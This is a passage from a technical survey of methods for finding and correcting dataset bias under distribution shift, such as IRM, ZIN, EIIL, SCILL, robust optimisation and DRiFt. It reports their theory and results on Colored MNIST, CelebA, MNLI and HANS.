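Lin and colleagues checked the result with two sets of coloured digits. Colored MNIST follows the first process, with shape as X₁ and colour as X₂. They built a counterpart, MCOLOR, that follows the second process, with colour as the core feature and shape as the biased one. In both test sets, the biased feature matches the label only 10% of the time.

They compared standard training with three other methods. LfF ("learning from failures") gives more weight to examples that a deliberately biased model gets wrong. EIIL, from *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020), uses a reference model to infer the environments. IRM, from Arjovsky and colleagues, looks for features for which the same classifier is best in every environment. It was the only one of the four methods to receive the true environments. The table gives the test accuracy of each method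 and of a model trained on the core feature alone.

| Method | Receives environments | Colored MNIST (shape is core) | MCOLOR (colour is core) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Standard training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Core feature only | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |

Standard training, LfF and EIIL each did well on one dataset and badly on the other. Their training accuracies barely differ between the two: 86.4% and 86.3% for standard training, 76.7% and 76.6% for LfF, and 72.5% and 74.0% for EIIL. This is as expected if each method learned the same rule both times, since the training data are statistically the same. Standard training and LfF mostly relied on colour, and EIIL mostly relied on shape. IRM's training accuracy, by contrast, went from 71.4% to 84.9%, because the environments led it to learn a different rule.

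EIIL failed on MCOLOR because it learned to ignore the core feature. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* proves that the environments EIIL guesses contrast most sharply when the reference model relies only on the biased feature. A standard reference model relies mainly on the stronger cue, which is the biased feature in Colored MNIST but the core feature in MCOLOR.

In a simulation by Lin and colleagues, a small change in the core feature's reliability reversed which method did better. The biased feature pointed to the correct label in about 85% of training examples. When the core feature was 80% reliable, EIIL reached 49.2% accuracy in the worst test environment, compared with 25.8% for standard training. When the core feature was 90% reliable, EIIL fell to 16.8% and standard training rose to 57.3%, probably again because the core feature had become the stronger cue.

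The theorem therefore shows only that no method given just pooled inputs and labels can find the core features under every process that could have produced them. A method can still succeed when its inductive bias fits the dataset, which may be true for many real datasets. Lin and colleagues believe this is why such methods have improved results in the settings their inventors considered. However, a developer can't confirm the fit from the training data.

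Recording which environment each example comes from helps only if the bias differs between environments. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this for a linear model with Gaussian noise in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* In their model, if the biased features relate to the label in the same way in every environment, no amount of data can identify the core features. The environments then all have the same distribution, so dividing the data by environment adds no information.

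Zhou and colleagues also construct cases in which exhaustive search could find the core feature from a moderate amount of data, but any fast algorithm for finding it would violate a hardness assumption about a related search problem. This second result is less relevant to bias than it may seem, because the difficulty lies in finding one predictive combination among a great many variables. The biased feature is easy to spot because its covariance with the label changes between environments.

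### Unlabeled examples from deployment

Developers often have inputs from Q without labels, such as the sentences that users type. In the counterexample, they could use these to see that something had changed, but not which feature was responsible. X₁ and X₂ agree in 67.5% of training examples, but they might agree in only 30% of examples from Q. In that case, if X₁ is core, X₂ now matches the label 10% of the time, and if X₂ is core, X₁ now matches the label 21% of the time. The unlabeled data are identical in both cases, but the best predictions are different.

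Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, had already studied learners that receive labeled examples from P and unlabeled examples from Q. They asked which assumptions guarantee a low error on Q. Besides covariate shift, they considered two:

- **Similar inputs.** The distance d = 2 sup |P(A) − Q(A)| is small, where A ranges over the sets of inputs on which two classifiers from the chosen class disagree.
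- **A shared classifier.** Some classifier in the class does well on both distributions, so that λ, the smallest possible sum of the errors on P and Q, is small.

Similar inputs and a shared classifier are enough together, because by an earlier result the error of any classifier in the class differs between P and Q by at most λ + d. Ben-David and colleagues proved that covariate shift cannot replace either condition. For any learning algorithm and any sample sizes, there is a case that satisfies covariate shift and one of the other two conditions in which the algorithm has an error of at least 50% on Q with probability at least one half.

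Their proof has the same structure as the counterexample of Lin and colleagues. The possible inputs are evenly spaced points on a line. P covers the odd-numbered points, which are all labeled 0, and Q covers the even-numbered points. A classifier that cuts the line at a threshold can hardly distinguish the two sets, so d is small. The even-numbered points could all be labeled 1 or all be labeled 0. Covariate shift holds in both cases because no point occurs under both distributions. The algorithm receives the same data in both cases, and its error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more.

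The argument uses separate points, but Ben-David and colleagues note that giving the missing points a very small probability changes nothing important. They also argue that real data often resemble this case, since the possible inputs far outnumber any sample. Very few of the sentence pairs that users write will occur in MNLI, so covariate shift alone puts almost no constraint on what their labels should be.

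They also show that unlabeled data can make predictions worse. A common correction gives more weight to training examples that resemble the inputs from Q. Suppose inputs lie between 0 and 1, and Q covers only a short stretch at the top end. Training examples there have the label 1, but those in a wider stretch just below have the label 0. The classifier can only predict 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. Standard training then produces a classifier that predicts 0 at the top end, while weighted training produces one that predicts 1. Weighting therefore reduces the error on Q from 100% to 0% if the labels under Q are 1, but increases it from 0% to 100% if they are 0. As described, the second case violates the covariate shift assumption, but interleaving the points at the top end, as in the proof, restores it.

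For dataset bias, the condition of a shared classifier is often reasonable, since it assumes that a rule based on core features works under both distributions. The condition of similar inputs is more of a problem, because inputs on which a biased rule and a core rule disagree form one of the sets A, and they are rare in training but common in use. In the earlier worked example, the biased feature b and the core feature g disagree on 26% of training examples and 50% of examples from Q. The distance d is therefore at least 0.48, which makes the guarantee almost uninformative.

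### Preparing for every nearby distribution

If a developer can't find out what Q is, one option is to prepare for every distribution near P. Distributionally robust optimisation chooses the model with the lowest loss under the worst distribution in some set around P. A common choice is a ball that contains every distribution q with

E_P[f(q(x, y)/p(x, y))] ≤ δ,

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0 and δ is a radius that the developer sets. The ratio q/p acts as a weight on each example, so the model trains against the least favourable weighting that the ball allows. Nobody has to name a biased feature.

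Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that this approach tends to produce the standard model in classification. If every error counts equally, the least favourable weighting gives more weight to all misclassified examples, so the worst-case error depends only on the model's error rate on P. Unless the ball is so large that the worst-case error reaches 100%, the model with the fewest errors on P also has the lowest worst-case error.

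The worked example shows the effect in numbers. With f(t) = (t − 1)², a model with error rate e on P has a worst-case error of

e + √(δ e(1 − e)),

until this reaches 100%. The smallest ball that includes the distribution on which b is random has δ ≈ 1.78. The standard model, which follows b, has an error of 10% on P and a worst-case error of 50%. The corrected model, which follows g, has an error of 20% on P and a worst-case error of 73%. Robust optimisation would therefore choose the standard model, although the corrected one is much better when b is random. The ball is too inclusive. It also contains distributions on which g fails more often than in training, and the corrected model's worst case is one of those.

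In practice, training minimises a smooth loss instead of the number of errors, and Hu and colleagues found a similar result for this case. With unlimited data and an unrestricted choice of models, robust training still has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best classifier for P. In binary classification with limited data, any solution that robust training converges to is also a stationary point of standard training with a steeper loss, which makes the model more sensitive to outliers. Robust training can therefore fail to help, and can even do harm.

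In their experiments with linear models, robust training did worse than standard training in all four tests where the frequencies of subcategories within each class could change. On a dataset of letters, for example, the worst-case error over such changes was 60.1% for robust training and 52.1% for standard training. A version of robust training that was given the subcategories lowered the worst-case error to 43.0%, but raised the error on the original distribution from 17.5% to 34.2%.

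This better version relies on the same assumption as the group formulation, that only the group sizes change. Hu and colleagues state that users must supply the groups from their knowledge of likely shifts. In the worked example, if the user groups the examples by whether b is right, the worst-case error is 50% for the standard model and 20% for the corrected one, so the method chooses correctly. If the user groups them by whether g is right, the worst-case errors are 10% and 73%, so the method chooses the standard model. By choosing the groups, the user is therefore specifying which feature is biased.

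### Shifts that no environment has shown

A developer with data from several environments has at least seen some of the ways in which the data can change. In 2024, Kostin, Gnecco and Yang, in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, worked out how much protection is possible when Q may also change in other ways. They study a regression problem in which the outcome is

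Y = β·X + ξ,

with the same coefficients β everywhere. Each environment shifts the inputs X by a different amount. A hidden common cause may affect both X and the noise ξ, so an ordinary regression can estimate β wrongly. The shifts make it possible to correct the estimate, but only in the directions in which the inputs actually moved.

If an input never shifted in the training data, its true coefficient c is unknown, so the developer has to assume a limit, such as c lying between −C and C. If the model uses the coefficient b and the input shifts by s under Q, the shift adds (c − b)²s² to the expected squared error. In the worst case, this is (C + |b|)²s², which is smallest when b = 0. The best model therefore ignores the input if the unseen shift may be large, but uses it to some extent if the shift can only be small, because the input's correlation with the outcome then still helps prediction.

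Even the best model has some error that no algorithm can avoid, because the term C²s² remains when b = 0 and grows with the square of the shift. Data from only one environment contain no examples of shift in any direction. If large shifts are possible in all directions, the theorem implies that the safest model ignores every input and predicts a constant, which leaves no bias to correct but makes the model useless.

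Kostin and colleagues tested their method on gene activity data, predicting one gene's activity from that of three others. The training data came from normal cells and from cells in which an experimenter had switched off one of the three genes. The test data included cells in which one of the other two was switched off. When the test data contained only the kind of shift seen in training, two existing methods designed for such shifts did best. Once a third of the test data came from unseen shifts, both did worse than ordinary regression. Their method did better than all three, and its advantage grew with the share of unseen shifts.

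The result depends on several assumptions about the part of Q that nobody has observed. The relation between inputs and outcome must be linear, and the shifts must be added to the inputs without directly changing the outcome or the hidden causes. The developer must also supply the limit C and an upper bound on the shift in each unseen direction. Kostin and colleagues describe the linear setting as their main limitation and leave classification to future work, so the method doesn't yet apply to a task like NLI. But it does replace the question of which features are biased with the sometimes easier question of how far each input might move.

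### Variables missing from the model's view

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) take a similar approach to language models in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*. They assume labeled texts from P and unlabeled texts from Q. The usual way to estimate a model's loss on Q is to weight the training examples by how much more common their features are under Q than under P, often combined with a second model that predicts the loss. Both steps can use only a numerical representation of the text, so they miss facts outside the text, such as who wrote it, and anything in the text that the representation doesn't capture.

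The proposed bound on the loss under Q is

adjusted loss + ρ C_Y C_D σ ν.

The data determine σ, which measures how poorly the observed features predict the loss, and ν, which measures how large the weights are. The other three quantities describe the omitted variables. C_Y is larger if those variables would explain more of the remaining variation in the loss, and C_D is larger if they would change the weights more. ρ measures how strongly these two effects are correlated. An omitted variable can cause error only if it both affects the loss and differs in frequency between P and Q.

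The data can't determine ρ, C_Y or C_D. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael suggest choosing plausible values by hiding some known features, measuring how much difference they make, and assuming that the truly missing variables matter about as much. A developer can then report the bound as a cautious estimate of performance, or train a model to minimise it.

One experiment used GPT-4.1 and MATH, a set of competition problems that the model had probably seen in training. When other researchers had changed the problems so that they required different reasoning, the standard adjustment overestimated GPT-4.1's performance. It also overestimated performance, but by less, when only surface details such as the numbers had changed. With large enough values for the omitted variables, the bound matched the true performance in both cases.

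Training against the bound helped only up to a point. The EmoBank task was to predict how positive a sentence seems to readers, and writers had intended the training sentences to be more positive than the test sentences. The benefit peaked when the product ρC_YC_D was about 0.8. On a hate-speech dataset, with training comments from Reddit and test comments from the social network Gab, it peaked at about 0.06. Larger values eventually made performance worse on both datasets. The best value differed more than tenfold between the two tasks, and finding it required labels from Q.

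The bound also depends on two assumptions that no one can check for unmeasured variables. First, the expected loss given all variables, including the omitted ones, must be the same under P and Q. Second, every kind of case that occurs under Q must have some chance of occurring under P, which is hard to guarantee for language.

The bound also does not address the most familiar form of dataset bias, which involves features the model can detect, such as the word "not" in NLI. It limits only the strength of features missing from the representation, so it does not show which of the detectable features will stop being reliable.

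## What additional information makes the biased features identifiable

Environment labels can reveal which feature is core, as Lin and colleagues showed with their counterexample. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, uses these labels during training. It requires a record of which environment each example came from, but not a list of suspect features.

### Environment labels and IRM

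IRM splits a model into a representation Φ, which extracts features from the input, and a classifier w, which turns those features into a prediction. It solves

min over Φ and w of Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), subject to w being the best classifier on top of Φ in every environment e,

where Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e. With the squared or cross-entropy loss, the constraint means that the same value of Φ(x) must imply the same expected label in every environment.

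Suppose 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on green pasture, and 90% in another's. A classifier that uses the landscape should be more confident in the second country than in the first, so no single landscape classifier is best in both. Requiring one classifier to be best in both countries therefore excludes the landscape and allows the animal's shape. This works only if the loss rewards accurate probabilities. If only the number of errors counted, "green means cow" could be the best landscape rule in both countries, and the requirement would not exclude it.

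Arjovsky and colleagues also give a regression example in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. X₁ has variance σ², Y is X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. The best linear prediction from both inputs gives X₂ the weight σ²/(σ² + 1), which is 0.91 in an environment with σ² = 10 and 0.95 in one with σ² = 20. The best prediction from X₁ alone gives it the weight 1 in both environments. Minimising the worst loss over the two environments does not find this stable rule, because it amounts to minimising some weighted average of the two losses, and the best rule for any such average puts most of the weight on X₂. If X₂ no longer depends on Y when the model is used, the error can be arbitrarily large.

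The constraint is hard to impose exactly, because checking it requires finding the best classifier in every environment. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes the classifier to multiplication by w = 1 and minimises

Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ (dRᵉ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)²].

The derivative is zero if making all predictions slightly more or less extreme would not lower the loss in that environment. The parameter λ sets the weight given to invariance relative to accuracy.

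### How IRM can fail

Two environments suffice for the counterexample, but real data can contain many biased features. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies a model in which the label y is 1 or −1 and each feature equals y times some mean, plus Gaussian noise. The core features have the same means in every environment, while the biased features have means that depend on the environment. If the input is a linear mixture of these features and the representation is also linear, IRM's best solution ignores the biased features only when there are more environments than biased features.

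Several unstable features can combine into a stable one. Suppose one biased feature has a mean of 1 in the first environment and 2 in the second, while another has means of 2 and 1, with equal noise. Their sum has a mean of 3 in both environments, so the same classifier of the sum is best in both. The sum satisfies the constraint in invariant risk minimization (IRM) and improves prediction, so IRM uses it. A third environment in which both means are 1 would rule it out, but image and text datasets may have far more biased features than recorded environments.

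With non-linear representations, even many training environments may not be enough to identify the biased features. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that uses only core features near the training environments and all features elsewhere. When there are many biased features, this model has almost no penalty under invariant risk minimization (IRM) and makes the same predictions as the ideal invariant model on nearly all training data. In a sufficiently different environment, it makes the same predictions as the standard model on nearly all examples, and it can be wrong almost every time if the biased features' correlations with the label have reversed there. The theorem shows that IRM's objective permits such a model, but not that training would find it.

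*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that invariant risk minimization can fail with only two features. In the paper's simplified Colored MNIST, shape indicates the wrong label 10% of the time. Colour indicates the wrong label 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other, and 90% in the test environment. The table gives the squared-error losses with unlimited data.

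| Predictor | Loss in the two training environments | Loss in the test environment |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard training | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM with the exact constraint | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with a very large λ | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predicting 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 |

The first three predictors choose the same labels but differ in confidence, and IRMv1 lets colour affect its confidence even more than standard training does. Its penalty tests only whether rescaling all the predictions would reduce the loss, and a predictor can satisfy that condition in every environment without being invariant. Adding environments of the same kind doesn't help. The condition is linear in colour's error rate, so a predictor that satisfies it for two error rates satisfies it for all of them. On the original Colored MNIST, where colour is the stronger cue in training, IRMv1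 agrees with the exact version of IRM.

Sampling error also causes problems. To imitate a finite sample, Kamath and colleagues changed the features' error rates in three environments by at most half a percentage point. When the penalty was strictly enforced, this changed the solution from a correct invariant predictor to one that always outputs zero. A smaller penalty weight λ avoids this, but they know of no principled way to choose it. When they trained neural networks on the original Colored MNIST, IRMv1 clearly beat standard training on average. However, selecting an IRMv1 network by its results on the training environments would have produced one that did worse on the test data than always predicting zero.

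Even without these problems, IRM helps only with some shifts. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) reports that, under covariate shift, IRM and standard training converge to the same solution at the same rate as the amount of data grows. IRM has the advantage when the input includes effects of the label, like the colour in Colored MNIST, or when a hidden variable affects both the input and the label. In those cases, standard training stays biased however much data it receives.

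### Auxiliary variables such as time and place

Many datasets have no environment labels but do record when or where someone collected each example. ZIN, the method of Lin and colleagues, uses such an auxiliary variable Z to construct environments. A function ρ looks only at Z and divides each example's weight among K environments. The objective is

min over ω and Φ, max over ρ and ω₁, …, ω_K, of R(ω, Φ) + λ Σₖ [Rₖ(ω, Φ) − Rₖ(ωₖ, Φ)].

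R is the loss on all the data, and Rₖ is the part of it from environment k. ω is the classifier shared by all environments, and ωₖ is a classifier for environment k alone. The difference in brackets is how much the loss on environment k would fall if it had its own classifier. The maximisation searches for the division of the data that makes the total reduction largest, and the minimisation searches for features that keep the total small even under that division.

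Write H(Y | A) for the lowest expected loss anyone can achieve when predicting the label from A. ZIN finds the core features under two conditions:

1. Z adds nothing about the label once the core features are known: H(Y | core features, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | core features) for every ρ.
2. Z makes every biased feature vary: for each biased feature b there is some ρ for which H(Y | b) − H(Y | b, ρ(Z)) exceeds a positive constant.

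Suppose the photographs of cows and camels are dated, and the share of cows on pasture has changed over the years. Once the animal's shape is known, the date doesn't help predict the species, so the first condition holds. The landscape predicts the species better in some years than in others, so the second condition holds for the landscape.

Both conditions are also necessary. If the first fails, some division of the data makes the core features look unstable, and the penalty makes the model drop some of them. In the extreme case, Z is the label itself, and the function ρ can put all the cows in one environment and all the camels in the other. Predicting the same animal every time is then perfect within each environment, so even using the animal's shape incurs a penalty. Using each example's serial number as Z is just as bad, because ρ can then sort the examples in any way, including by label.

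If the second condition fails, some biased feature predicts the label equally well under every division. Using it incurs no penalty and lowers the loss, so the model keeps it. Zhou and colleagues describe a similar failure when all environments contain the same bias.

A developer can't confirm either condition without knowing which features are core. Lin and colleagues recommend relying on causal knowledge instead. Z should neither directly cause the label nor result from it, and any connection between the two should run through the core features. This requires understanding where Z comes from, which may be easier than listing every bias. The proofs cover choosing among given features and linear combinations of them, but not features that a neural network has to extract from an image.

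The method nevertheless helped on images. In one experiment on CelebA, the task was to recognise whether a person was smiling, and Lin and colleagues selected the data so that gender predicted the answer. They withheld gender from ZIN and gave it up to seven other annotated attributes: young, blond hair, eyeglasses, high cheekbones, big nose, bags under the eyes and chubby.

| Method | Average test accuracy | Accuracy in the worst test environment |
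|---|---:|---:|
| Standard training | 70.8% | 47.6% |
| ZIN with one attribute | 70.8% | 47.6% |
| ZIN with four attributes | 75.2% | 63.5% |
| ZIN with seven attributes | 76.3% | 67.3% |
| IRM with environments based on gender | 78.4% | 75.0% |

One attribute made no difference, presumably because it did not divide the data in a way that exposed the bias. Seven attributes recovered about 70% of the gap between standard training and IRM. One of the seven, high cheekbones, is questionable because annotators may well see them more often on smiling faces, which would violate the first condition.

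A test on satellite data shows how much such a violation can reduce accuracy. Models were trained to identify land cover types on data from outside Africa, then tested on data from Africa. Standard training reached 58.3% accuracy. ZIN reached 66.1% with latitude and longitude as Z, but only 62.5% with climate variables. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to climate's direct role in predicting land cover. Adding climate variables as ordinary inputs also lowered the accuracy of standard training, to 54.8%.

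In the house-price prediction task, Z was the year of construction. The training houses were built from 1900 to 1950 and the test houses in the following fifty years. ZIN's worst-case squared error was 0.48, compared with 0.67 for standard training and 0.68 for IRM with each decade as an environment. Dividing the data into plausible but arbitrary environments can therefore work no better than leaving it undivided.

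### Environments inferred from a biased model

If there is no suitable auxiliary variable either, a method can try to infer environments from the inputs and labels. EIIL, the method of *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, does this in three steps:

1. Train a reference model, usually by standard training.
2. Keep this model fixed, and divide the examples between two environments so that its predictions violate IRM's constraint as strongly as possible.
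3. Train a new model on these environments with IRM, or with a method that minimises the loss in the worse environment.

If the reference model relies only on a biased feature, the most extreme division puts the majority of examples, where that feature predicts the label correctly, in one environment and the remaining minority in the other. These environments differ much more than two in which colour predicts the label correctly 80% and 90% of the time. On Waterbirds, the two environments mostly separated birds on their usual background from birds on the other one, and worst-group accuracy improved by 18% over standard training.

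EIIL assigns each example to an environment individually, with access to its label. This is like using a serial number as Z, so ZIN's guarantee doesn't apply. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) derives two criteria that inferred environments must meet to work, assuming, as He and colleagues do, that the core and biased features are independent given the label.

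The falsity exposure criterion requires that if any quantity h computed from the biased features has the same relation to the label y in every inferred environment, then h is useless for predicting y, meaning p(y | h) = p(y). Otherwise a model can use h without penalty.

The label balance criterion requires the ratio between any two labels to be the same in every inferred environment. To see why, take a model f that uses only core features. Among examples with the same label, its outputs have the same distribution in every environment, so Bayes' rule gives

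p(y | f, e) ∝ p(f | y) p(y | e).

If p(y | e) differs between environments, the same output implies different label probabilities in each, so the penalty applies even to a model that does not rely on the biased features.

On MNLI, EIIL violates this criterion. The ratio of the first label to the second was 2.87 in one inferred environment and 0.17 in the other. Suppose a core feature multiplies the odds of the first label by 4. Considering only these two labels, an example with that feature would have a 92% probability of the first label in one environment and 40% in the other. IRM would treat this core feature as unstable.

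### A weaker bias behind a stronger one

Proposition 4.5 of Chen and colleagues shows that balanced labels are not enough. It concerns two biased features of unequal strength that, given the label, are independent of each other and of the core feature. Chen and colleagues built a dataset of this kind, PC-MNIST, by adding a small black patch to one of two corners of coloured digit images. In the training data, colour matches the label 90% of the time, shape 75%, and the patch's position 70%. In the test data, colour and patch position are random.

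Suppose the reference model makes the best possible use of the two biased features. Colour multiplies the odds of the label it indicates by 9, while the patch multiplies the odds of its label by 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.3, so the model always predicts the label that colour indicates, even when the patch indicates the other. The majority environment therefore contains exactly the examples where colour indicates the correct label, whatever the position of the patch.

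| Feature | Matches the label in all training data | In the majority environment | In the minority environment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Colour | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Patch | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Colour is now unstable. The patch is independent of colour given the label, so dividing the examples by colour leaves the patch's reliability unchanged and makes it as stable as shape. IRM therefore removes colour but keeps both the patch and shape. The labels are equally common in both environments, so label balance holds and only falsity exposure fails.

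Under the proposition, the final model depends on the patch but need not always follow it. With these numbers, an ideal final model still predicts the label that shape indicates, because shape multiplies the odds by 3, more than the patch does. The patch changes only the model's confidence, which is 87.5% when shape and patch agree and 56% when they disagree. If shape were right less than 70% of the time, the model would follow the patch whenever they disagreed. A real network may come close to that threshold, because it does not recognise every digit correctly.

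SCILL, the remedy that Chen and colleagues propose, replaces the division into majority and minority:

1. Sort the examples by the reference model's output, and keep splitting them at the median until the output no longer predicts the label within each part.
2. Weight each example by p(y)/p(y | e), so that every part has the same mix of labels.
3. Train with an invariance penalty across the parts.

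With an ideal reference model, PC-MNIST splits into parts that each contain a single combination of colour and patch. After the weighting, neither feature predicts the label in any part or in the data as a whole, but shape still does. Chen and colleagues prove that the best solution then relies on no biased features, provided the reference model relies only on biased features. In this ideal case, the weights are proportional to 1/p(y | b), as in the weighting correction for known biases, and the method adds the invariance penalty to that correction.

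SCILL did better than EIIL. With IRM's penalty and settings chosen on held-out training data, EIIL scored 50.6% on the PC-MNIST test data, no better than standard training, and SCILL scored 62.5%. With settings chosen on data from the test distribution, EIIL scored 63.6% and SCILL scored 67.5%. Both parts of SCILL seem necessary. Without the weights, it scored 51.0% with settings chosen on held-out training data.

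On HANS, SCILL reached 69.1% after training on MNLI, compared with 65.4% for EIIL and 64.9% for standard training. But a product of experts, a simpler method, reached 69.2% with the same reference model, so SCILL showed no clear gain over it. That reference model used hand-made measures of word overlap, the cue that HANS tests, so the HANS result is evidence about a known bias. Only the PC-MNIST experiment, where the reference model came from standard training, tests whether SCILL works without knowing the bias in advance.

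### Hidden causes that shift

IRM, ZIN and SCILL all assume that some observed features keep the same relation to the label. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) argue that this is often false because an unobserved variable affects both the inputs and the label, a problem called hidden confounding. One of their examples is predicting which US households receive food stamps. A state's economic policies may influence both household income and the receipt of food stamps, so the same income can imply a different probability of receipt in another state.

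The relation that a model can learn is

p(y | x) = Σᵤ p(y | x, u) p(u | x).

When the distribution of U changes, p(y | x) can change too, even if p(y | x, u) is the same everywhere and x is a direct cause of y.

Suppose Y = X − 2U, where U is 0, 5 and 10 in three environments, and X varies slightly around U in each. Within an environment, Y rises by 1 when X rises by 1. But the average of Y is 0, −5 and −10 in the three environments, so a regression on the pooled data shows Y falling as X rises. This reversal is known as Simpson's paradox. In a similar simulation, Reddy and colleagues found that standard regression learned the wrong direction, and that IRM and two other methods designed for shifts behaved similarly.

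Adding summary statistics of the inputs X for each environment, such as the mean, recovered the right direction because these statistics carry information about U. An observed proxy for U improved the predictions further. Using the summary statistics in a new environment requires a batch of unlabeled inputs from it, and assumes that the statistics relate to U there as they did in training.

The evidence from real data is suggestive but not decisive. On eight tabular datasets, gradient-boosted decision trees trained in the standard way averaged 77.0% accuracy on shifted data, compared with 73.3% for a standard neural network and 64.9% for IRM. These figures average over five random choices of training settings, which probably puts IRM at a disadvantage because it depends heavily on λ. Restricting the trees to inputs that are clearly causes of the label lowered their accuracy to 69.9%, but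 adding inputs that are arguably causes raised it to 76.7%. Adding the remaining inputs slightly lowered the neural network's accuracy. Most of the gain from using all inputs may therefore come from a fuller list of causes.

Reddy and colleagues also offer a proof that a model should learn relations specific to each environment under hidden confounding. The conference version, *When Shift Happens* (2026), makes the same claim. The 2025 proof implies that features are exactly as informative about the label in the pooled data as within each environment, which isn't true in general. If nearly all households in one state were poor and received food stamps, and nearly all in another were rich and did not, income would predict receipt almost perfectly in the pooled data and hardly at all within either state. The simulation and the formula for p(y | x) support the objection better than the theorem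 does.

The objection affects which features count as core. Lin and colleagues treat the direct causes of the label as core, and these causes are also stable if the model observes every cause that matters. If a hidden cause shifts, income is still a cause of receiving food stamps, but its relation to the label changes, so it becomes a biased feature.

Conversely, an input that has no effect on the label can make predictions more stable by serving as a proxy for the hidden cause. In the numerical example, X alone is not a core feature, but X and U together are. Whether a feature is core therefore depends on what else the model observes and on how Q can differ from P. Without a good proxy for U, there may be no useful core feature to identify, and a method that requires invariance may have nothing to predict from.

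## Controlled experiments with a planted or named bias

The most direct way to test a correction is to choose a bias, train on data that contain it and test on data where it no longer holds. Some researchers plant the bias, for example by adding a token that gives away the label. Others use a bias identified in earlier work, such as word overlap in MNLI. In both cases the experimenter knows what the model should ignore, which makes it much easier to find the cause of a failure. But the correction also uses this knowledge, since someone has to supply a bias-only model or a set of groups. Success is therefore evidence only that the correction works on the bias the experimenter specified, and it may not work on unknown biases.

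### A planted label in SNLI

He et al. tested DRiFt, their version of the product of experts, by writing the name of a label and the word "and" in front of every hypothesis in SNLI. In the training data, they used the correct label with a probability they call the cheating rate, and a random label otherwise. In the test data, they always used a random label. At a cheating rate of 0.9, the planted label is correct in about 93% of training examples, because the random labels are also right a third of the time.

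The bias-only model was a BERT classifier that received the whole hypothesis, not just the planted label. This imitates a developer who suspects the hypotheses but doesn't know exactly what is wrong with them. The test is therefore slightly closer to the unknown-bias case than most planted-bias tests, although the developer still has to know which sentence to suspect.

He and colleagues trained three NLI models this way: BERT, a recurrent network called ESIM, and a simpler model called DA that compares the words of the two sentences and ignores their order. Standard training worked under a mild bias, but accuracy fell substantially once the cheating rate exceeded about 0.6. At 0.9, it was about 20 points lower than without planted labels. DRiFt's accuracy fell by at most about 5 points.

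With no planted labels, however, DRiFt did worse than standard training, because a hypothesis contains useful information as well as bias. He and colleagues also compared DRiFt with an ideal correction that drops every example with a correct planted label and trains on the rest. This correction did better than standard training throughout, but it too lost accuracy at high cheating rates, when few examples remained. Some of DRiFt's loss therefore probably comes from a shortage of informative examples rather than remaining bias.

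At a cheating rate of 1, the planted label explains the training data perfectly, and every model guessed at random on the test data.

### Word overlap and the choice of bias-only model

HANS tests a naturally occurring bias. In its lexical-overlap subset, the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis, in any order. In the subsequence subset, the hypothesis consists of consecutive words from the premise, as in the premise "The senator near the lawyer danced" and the hypothesis "The lawyer danced". In the constituent subset, the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, as in the premise "The lawyers resigned, or the artist slept" and the hypothesis "The artist slept".

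He et al. trained on MNLI with three bias-only models. The first used only the hypothesis, the second used a bag of words from both sentences, and the third used hand-made features, including the overlapping words, the share of words in common, the presence of negation and the difference in length. The third model matches the bias in HANS so closely that on its own it never identified a non-entailment there.

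The table gives BERT's F1 scores for non-entailments. F1 combines precision, the share of a model's "non-entailment" predictions that are right, with recall, the share of non-entailments it correctly labels. A model that always predicts "entailment" scores 0 for non-entailments and 66.7 for entailments.

| Training method for BERT | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
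| Standard | 7.8 | 0.4 | 11.9 |
| DRiFt, hypothesis only | 79.8 | 23.7 | 40.8 |
| DRiFt, bag of words | 75.2 | 29.5 | 40.3 |
| DRiFt, hand-made overlap features | 70.9 | 41.2 | 61.0 |

BERT's scores for entailments also rose in all nine cases, so DRiFt did not simply make it answer "non-entailment" more often. The hand-made features worked best on the subsequence and constituent subsets, by about 12 and 20 points. The hypothesis-only model did best on the lexical overlap subset, by about 5 points, even though it has no access to the premise and so can't measure overlap.

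This exception may be partly noise. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) trained a standard BERT model on MNLI five times. Its accuracy on the lexical-overlap non-entailments averaged 38.9%, with a standard deviation of 18.8 points across runs. For the two weaker models that He and colleagues tested, the hand-made features gave the best non-entailment scores on all three subsets.

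He and colleagues also tried removing every training example that the bias-only model got right. With the hand-made features, the resulting BERT model scored 66.0 for non-entailments on lexical overlap but only 10.0 for entailments. It had mostly replaced one bad rule with the opposite one. DRiFt lowers the influence of such examples without discarding them, and it did much less damage on ordinary data:

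| Bias-only model used in DRiFt | BERT on SNLI | BERT on MNLI | ESIM on MNLI | DA on MNLI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (standard training) | 90.8% | 84.5% | 78.1% | 72.2% |
| Hypothesis only | 89.8% | 84.3% | 75.0% | 68.6% |
| Bag of words | 84.7% | 82.1% | 68.8% | 56.3% |
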